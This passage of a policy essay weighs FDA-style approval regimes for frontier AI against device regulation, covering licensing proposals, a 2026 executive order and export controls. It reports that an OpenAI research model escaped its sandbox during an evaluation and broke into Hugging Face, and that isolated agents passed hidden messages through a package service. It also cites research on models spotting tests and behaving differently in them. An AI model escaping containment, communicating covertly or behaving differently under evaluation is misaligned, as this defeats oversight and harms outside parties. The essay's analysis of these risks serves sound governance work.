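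After release, companies would report incidents, including near misses, and share their plans for changing the model. The regulator could inspect the companies and demand evidence. Developers and websites that host models would have to restrict or withdraw harmful models.

The second approval is the strongest part of the plan because it restores the stated use that device reviewers need to weigh benefits and risks. The first is harder to make work because, as Stein and Dunlop accept, nobody has agreed on adequate tests for general-purpose models. They would therefore begin with disclosure and exploratory evidence and set thresholds later. Until then, the regulator could easily justify refusing a company that hid information, but would struggle to justify refusing one that disclosed everything.

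The independent audits would also go further than the FDA does. For example, Abbott sponsored the trial that supported its own heart clip, and the FDA checked the records afterwards.

### *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* would require permission for both training and release. Its main model is the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, although it also borrows from drug approval. It imagines a Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy and divides the process into five phases:

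1. The developer discusses its plans with the regulator and reports how much computing it will use. Only models that need more than 10^26 operations normally continue, a threshold that excluded every model in existence in 2024.
2. The developer applies for authorisation to train. It describes the model, its training schedule, its safety measures and the security of its data centres, and predicts how capable the model will be at various points in training. A board of officials and independent experts checks these claims before training may start.
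3. During training, the developer tests the model at those points. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the board can demand tighter security or stop the run. Meanwhile the regulator writes a "certification basis", which lists everything the developer must prove before release, and the developer plans an experiment for each item.
4. The developer carries out the experiments and explains how the results satisfy each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. If satisfied, it issues a document stating exactly how the developer may deploy the model.
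5. After release, the developer and the regulator keep testing the model as people find new ways to get more out of it. The developer reports incidents, and the regulator can inspect, fine it or revoke the certificate.

Having companies predict a model's capabilities in advance would give them a reason to be accurate, since they would risk a pause if they guessed too low and have to pay for unnecessary security if they guessed too high. The regulator would also learn from the predictions how well developers understand what they are building.

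The plan is much less specific about what a developer would have to prove. Aircraft rules can set exact thresholds, such as requiring a twin-engine aircraft to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the runway. The report has no list of comparable requirements for AI, and says in a footnote that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the report itself. It suggests starting with broad principles and letting developers combine several kinds of evidence into an argument for safety, which would leave much to the regulator's judgement.

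The computing threshold may also become outdated. The best model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion outperformed it. If small models keep improving, a fixed threshold will miss a growing share of dangerous models.

The report cites the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 to support its choice of model. That figure leaves out foreign crashes of FAA-certified aircraft. A flawed flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX led to two of these crashes, which killed 346 people. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that aviation companies have under-reported changes to avoid costs such as retraining pilots.

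*Certified Safe* proposes a regulator that would consider safety and security but not effectiveness, which the FDA reviews alongside safety. The regulator would therefore have no benefits to weigh against a risk it could not rule out.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, said that AI models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI".

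The plan they drafted was much milder. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release so that officials and selected companies could find and fix security weaknesses. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on fears in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's supporters had asked for mandatory testing.

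Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* calls the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 the most significant change. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counts the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, not from its public release.

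The review covers only a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model exceeds a classified threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The designation only determines which models the government would like to see early, and does not stop their release.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section of the order to create a licence, but Congress could still create one, and the president keeps any powers he has under other laws. Tech Policy Press reads the clause more broadly, as explicitly forbidding an FDA for AI.

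| Plan | What needs permission | Who tests | Standard | Who can refuse | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Work above a set capability | Developer and independent auditors | Safety standards, not yet written | New agency | Keep to the standards |
| Marcus | Large-scale release | Not specified | Benefits against risks | FDA-like agency | Monitoring and recall |
| Senators' framework | Being a developer | Developer, subject to audit | Sound risk and testing programmes | Independent body | Report incidents |
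| Senators' bill | Release | Department of Energy | Taking part | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Supply information on request |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Release, perhaps development | Developer and outside experts | Safety standards | Licensing authority | Reassess when new facts emerge |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Release and critical uses | Developer and independent auditors | Disclosure first, thresholds later | AI and sector regulators | Report incidents and changes |
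| *Certified Safe* | Training run and release | Developer; regulator repeats a sample | A list agreed for each model | Federal AI Administration | Retest, report, accept inspections |
| Order 14409 | Nothing | Government, if the developer agrees | Classified cyber threshold | Nobody | None |

Marcus's plan, *Safe before sale*, *Certified Safe* and the release licence in *Frontier AI Regulation* all amount to true approval, because someone could block a particular model after examining the evidence. Altman's licence might also amount to approval, depending on what the agency required. The senators' framework would license companies rather than individual models, and the order offers voluntary testing.

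### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, according to the company's announcement. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said that the rule was too complex to enforce and that it had to shut the models down. Cato says the models stayed offline for weeks, and that Fable came back after private talks, with stricter safeguards that route more requests to weaker models. It adds that OpenAI also delayed ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

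The dispute concerned an alleged jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that another private organisation had reported. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to Cato, the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no expert report.

Cato argues that the order has created "a licensing system in disguise" that is in some ways worse than an open one. Cato also dislikes FDA-style approval, which it expects to lead to regulatory capture and political favouritism. But if Congress had set up such a process, officials would have to apply technical criteria tied to specific risks, publish their reasons and let companies appeal. The comparison with devices supports this argument, since device makers have a published standard to meet and Anthropic had none.

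Cato goes too far in saying the episode shows that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests. Anthropic says it had cooperated, so the case suggests that cooperation offers little protection. That is also a serious problem, because companies have less reason to volunteer if the government can still shut down their models.

In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach, and they defended the draft order as a remedy. The government adopted a version of it, but the controls followed anyway, so voluntary review was evidently not enough.

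A licensing law might not protect an approved model from other federal restrictions. A president could still use export controls against it unless Congress restricted that power. A clause in the 1976 Medical Device Amendments protects device makers from state law, and AI companies would need one that protects them from the rest of the federal government. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably also dismiss the head of the licensing agency. A statute would still give a company written reasons that it could challenge in court.

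### New calls for approval and outside testing

In a podcast on 6 October, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, called for companies to have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). According to *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), he had recently attended a closed briefing with US senators and came away slightly more optimistic, though he noted that the senators who attended were already more concerned about AI than most.

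According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton wanted a requirement for AI at least as strict as the FDA's for drugs, which he estimated takes around a billion dollars of work to satisfy. Device approval costs far less, even by the manufacturers' own estimates. 凤凰网 also reported that OpenAI had just shelved its latest model because tests had raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. Hinton would give a regulator the power to make that decision.

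He guessed that the situation would become much worse within a year or two. A new agency would have trouble moving that fast. The FDA took two years after the 1976 Amendments just to issue its rule on what counts as valid evidence for a device.

In Congress, the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) combines a ban with permits. Other plans would keep the June order and add outside checks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, and no outsider checks for mistakes. Liu proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which are now secret or do not exist. Federal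 agencies would still make the final decisions. The plan would improve audits, but developers could still release their models whatever the assessors found.

The FDA also writes and applies standards, but it publishes its rules and often its evidence, so outsiders such as Dhruva and colleagues can check its work. Liu's proposal would show the classified tests to assessors but not to the public. The research centres have the advantage of taking no money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department. The NSA is part of that department, so the centres would be checking the judgement of one of their sponsor's own agencies.

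## Whether AI meets the conditions that device approval relies on

Approval works for medical devices partly because the industry meets conditions that the law assumes. The FDA can tell one device from another, knows roughly which injuries to look for, and can find the manufacturers. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list these conditions and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They work mainly from drug regulation but say that device regulation follows many of the same principles. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), names premarket approval of Class III devices as an example.

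### Why a veto makes companies test more

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Many rules have only one of these elements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results but did not make permission to proceed depend on them.

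The combination changes how companies behave. If a company would launch a device it thought 70 per cent likely to work, but the regulator wants to be 95 per cent sure, the company has to run trials it would otherwise have skipped, and run them the way the regulator wants.

Companies also expect to submit other products for review later. In medicine the newest products earn the most, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company wants reviewers to trust it. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, whose models go out of date much faster than drugs or devices.

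### A product that keeps changing

A device's approval covers a particular design, and the maker needs a PMA supplement for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. Hip implants of a given model are nearly identical, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients.

An AI model is harder to define as a single product than a medical device is. Its behavior can change through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks. Customers can often do both, so an approved model may behave very differently in a customer's product. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, the regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and whether an incident involving one version is evidence about the others.

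Device law partly accommodates products that change after approval. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without filing a supplement for each one. FDA guidance from 2024 explains how this works for AI software, which a company may want to retrain on new data. The FDA expects the device to keep the same intended use.

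An AI regulator could approve a similar plan for routine updates, which would weaken the objection that developers change their systems faster than anyone can review them. But a plan covers only the changes the maker foresees and controls. Outsiders routinely modify AI models, whereas surgeons do not redesign the TriClip before implanting it. Before approval, testers could try to allow for this by fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks and giving it powerful tools. They would still miss techniques invented later, so the regulator would need to be able to reopen its decision.

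Developers already accept a weak version of this duty. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A PMA supplement goes further because the company has to wait for the FDA's decision before making the change.

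The FDA's record with AI offers less guidance than the number of products suggests. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that most reached the market through 510(k) clearance, so few have had to meet the PMA standard. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) covers every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Some of the others may have good evidence of a different kind, since a company can use stored images to test software that reads scans. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking the public how it should assess devices that use generative AI, even though all of those have a stated medical purpose.

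### Models without an intended use

The FDA judges a device's safety and effectiveness by its intended use. A general-purpose model that writes software, tutors children and answers medical questions has no single target population and no agreed result that would count as success, so its effectiveness and its balance of benefits and risks are undefined. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) lists the difficulty of setting standards without reference to an application among the technical obstacles to licensing AI.

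Doctors also use devices off-label, for purposes outside their intended use, but a heart clip has a limited number of possible uses.

A regulator could avoid the problem by judging only named hazards, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. American drug law worked somewhat like this between 1938 and 1962, before effectiveness became part of the review. AI companies already sort their models this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and its related coverage, OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks.

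The approach is workable, but like the plan in *Certified Safe*, it leaves out the benefits. A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can help a thief or the bank's engineers. A regulator that considers only the risk of theft may reject some of the best defensive tools.

The regulator would also need a baseline for what people can do without the model. In 2023 a widely reported MIT exercise found that chatbots could point students without scientific training towards potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues tried the same thing with Wikipedia and got substantially similar pointers. They concluded that nobody had established how much risk the models added, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might work better. Those controls would not address cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. The Wikipedia comparison is weak evidence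 about models that a developer itself rates High, but a regulator should still ask what such a model adds to the baseline.

### Harms too rare to test for

Reviewers of drugs and devices usually know what might go wrong. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and they can measure it and estimate how often it leads to a transplant. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to some of the harms people have thought of for frontier AI, and they expect others that nobody has imagined. They compare the problem to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

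Even a well-defined harm is hard to rule out if it is rare. By the same arithmetic as for self-driving cars, testers need about 30 million independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model causes a given harm in fewer than one in 10 million uses. A model that passed could still cause almost 100 such harms a day if people used it a billion times a day.

A developer can run thirty million short automated conversations with a model, whereas that many trials of a heart valve would be impossible. Making the conversations representative is harder, because people find new uses for a model after its release and attackers keep searching for a prompt that works instead of choosing prompts at random. Testers also have to recognise harmful answers. Testing cannot sample some of the worst outcomes, such as a pandemic.

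Medicine often uses surrogate endpoints when outcomes are slow or rare. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields the FDA approves most or all new drugs on surrogates such as the growth of a tumour. The equivalent for AI is to test whether a model can carry out the steps of an attack. Doctors can check over time whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check a capability test against. The method is easier to validate for cyberattacks, which happen all the time, than for a loss of human control.

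Another problem with testing AI is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested, whereas a heart valve behaves the same way in a trial as outside it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues examined whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test example as more test-like than a random real one 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison score was 0.92. A model that recognises a test has the opportunity to behave better in it, though it will not necessarily do so.

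The problem remains. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of testing under the same heading as whether test results carry over to the real world. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited use by staff had exposed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, which pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and wrote new evaluations. The earlier ones may have missed the failures because they were too unlike long tasks, rather than because the model recognised them as tests. In either case, a regulator relying on them would have seen the model pass.

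One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI replays records from its coding assistant, Codex, to see how a new model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This should make a test harder for the model to spot, though old records cannot show what people will ask a more capable model to do.

### Danger before release

Makers of high-risk devices cannot easily hide their trials, because the FDA, the hospitals and the ethics boards know about them. Insurers also rarely pay for a product that no regulator recognises. Carpenter and Ezell treat this visibility as a condition that approval relies on, although it is far from complete even in medicine. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26.

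The bigger difference is that an AI model can do harm without ever reaching the market, while a failed implant can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company did not plan to release got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. It broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that agents supposed to be isolated from one another had left messages in an internal service for managing software packages and used the same service to get online.

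On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work went on for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the controls that followed. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, and requires the model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Staff use adds different risks because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. EconoTimes reports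 that OpenAI has delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they did not yet meet its safety standards.

The review before staff use resembles the permission a device maker needs before a human trial, because both come at the point where the product can first affect people outside the laboratory. A law requiring this review would catch dangers that a release licence would miss. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test that was supposed to be sealed off. To prevent that, a regulator would need more authority over security during research than the FDA has over a company's bench tests.

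In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The company would like these documents to become full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, but admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

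OpenAI's reviews differ from the FDA's mainly because the company runs them itself. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards on site. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Unlike FDA inspectors, these groups depend on the goodwill of the company they are examining.

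### Open weights and foreign developers

A manufacturer can recall an approved device that turns out to be dangerous. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its parameters, or weights, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the people who modify and deploy open models tend to lack the staff and inside information that thorough testing requires.

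Many developers are also outside the United States. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published the weights of highly capable models, and an American licensing requirement could not have stopped them. A Hoover Institution paper argues that a country can regulate how people use AI but cannot, by itself, limit which capabilities exist. Dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions work on frontier AI, much of the knowledge is public, and the computing power is for sale.

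A country can still benefit from a licence without controlling development everywhere. The United States could forbid companies from offering unapproved foreign models to its residents, much as it keeps unapproved foreign devices off the market, and most businesses would probably comply. A national licence offers limited protection against deliberate misuse, because a terrorist needs only one capable model that is free to download. It is more useful against accidents at the largest American laboratories, where the July break-in began.

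Regulators could use computing power to find developers who do not apply for a licence. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, so the companies that rent out computing could report suspicious runs. The expense also limits the number of developers to watch. But small models keep improving, and smaller groups can fine-tune an existing model for far less than it cost to train. Detection would therefore work best on the newest models and get worse as other developers caught up. Licensing might only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but the delay could give people time to fix vulnerable software.

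Even if detection worked, a government would have to build institutions before it could license AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a summary of an earlier version of Guha and colleagues' article, says licensing needs a dedicated agency, clear rules about who must apply, and standards for testing before sale. It expects setting these up to take "months, if not years", and warns that licensing could hold back safety research by smaller groups and entrench the largest companies. The summary finds many of the same problems in registration, disclosure and auditing, so a lighter system would not avoid them.

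### Time to learn

Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles the most serious. A regulator would struggle to enforce rules on testing, development and release, and AI evaluations do not provide the large samples and well-defined risks that medical reviewers work with. They think the second obstacle may be more important. But they write that nothing in their comparison is "an impossibility result", and they take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate AI.

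One reason for their caution is that regulation created some of the conditions it now relies on. Drug trials are easy to observe partly because companies must register experimental drugs with the FDA, and companies employ compliance staff because regulators expect reports. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and device approval took about half a century. European drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA but moved towards its standards, and many observers now consider them stricter. Carpenter suggests in the draft that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere, which would make it less risky to try parts of an approval system before adopting all of it.

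Regulators can learn this way only if the mistakes are survivable. The poisoned medicine of 1937 led to a better law, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks could create conditions "from which it is hard to escape". OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and within four months it had rebuilt its research systems and published new rules. A regulator cannot assume that the first serious failure will be so mild. That is a reason to start regulating before the tests meet a device reviewer's standard, although it does not settle how strict the first rules should be. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the harshest restriction just because someone can imagine AI ending the world.
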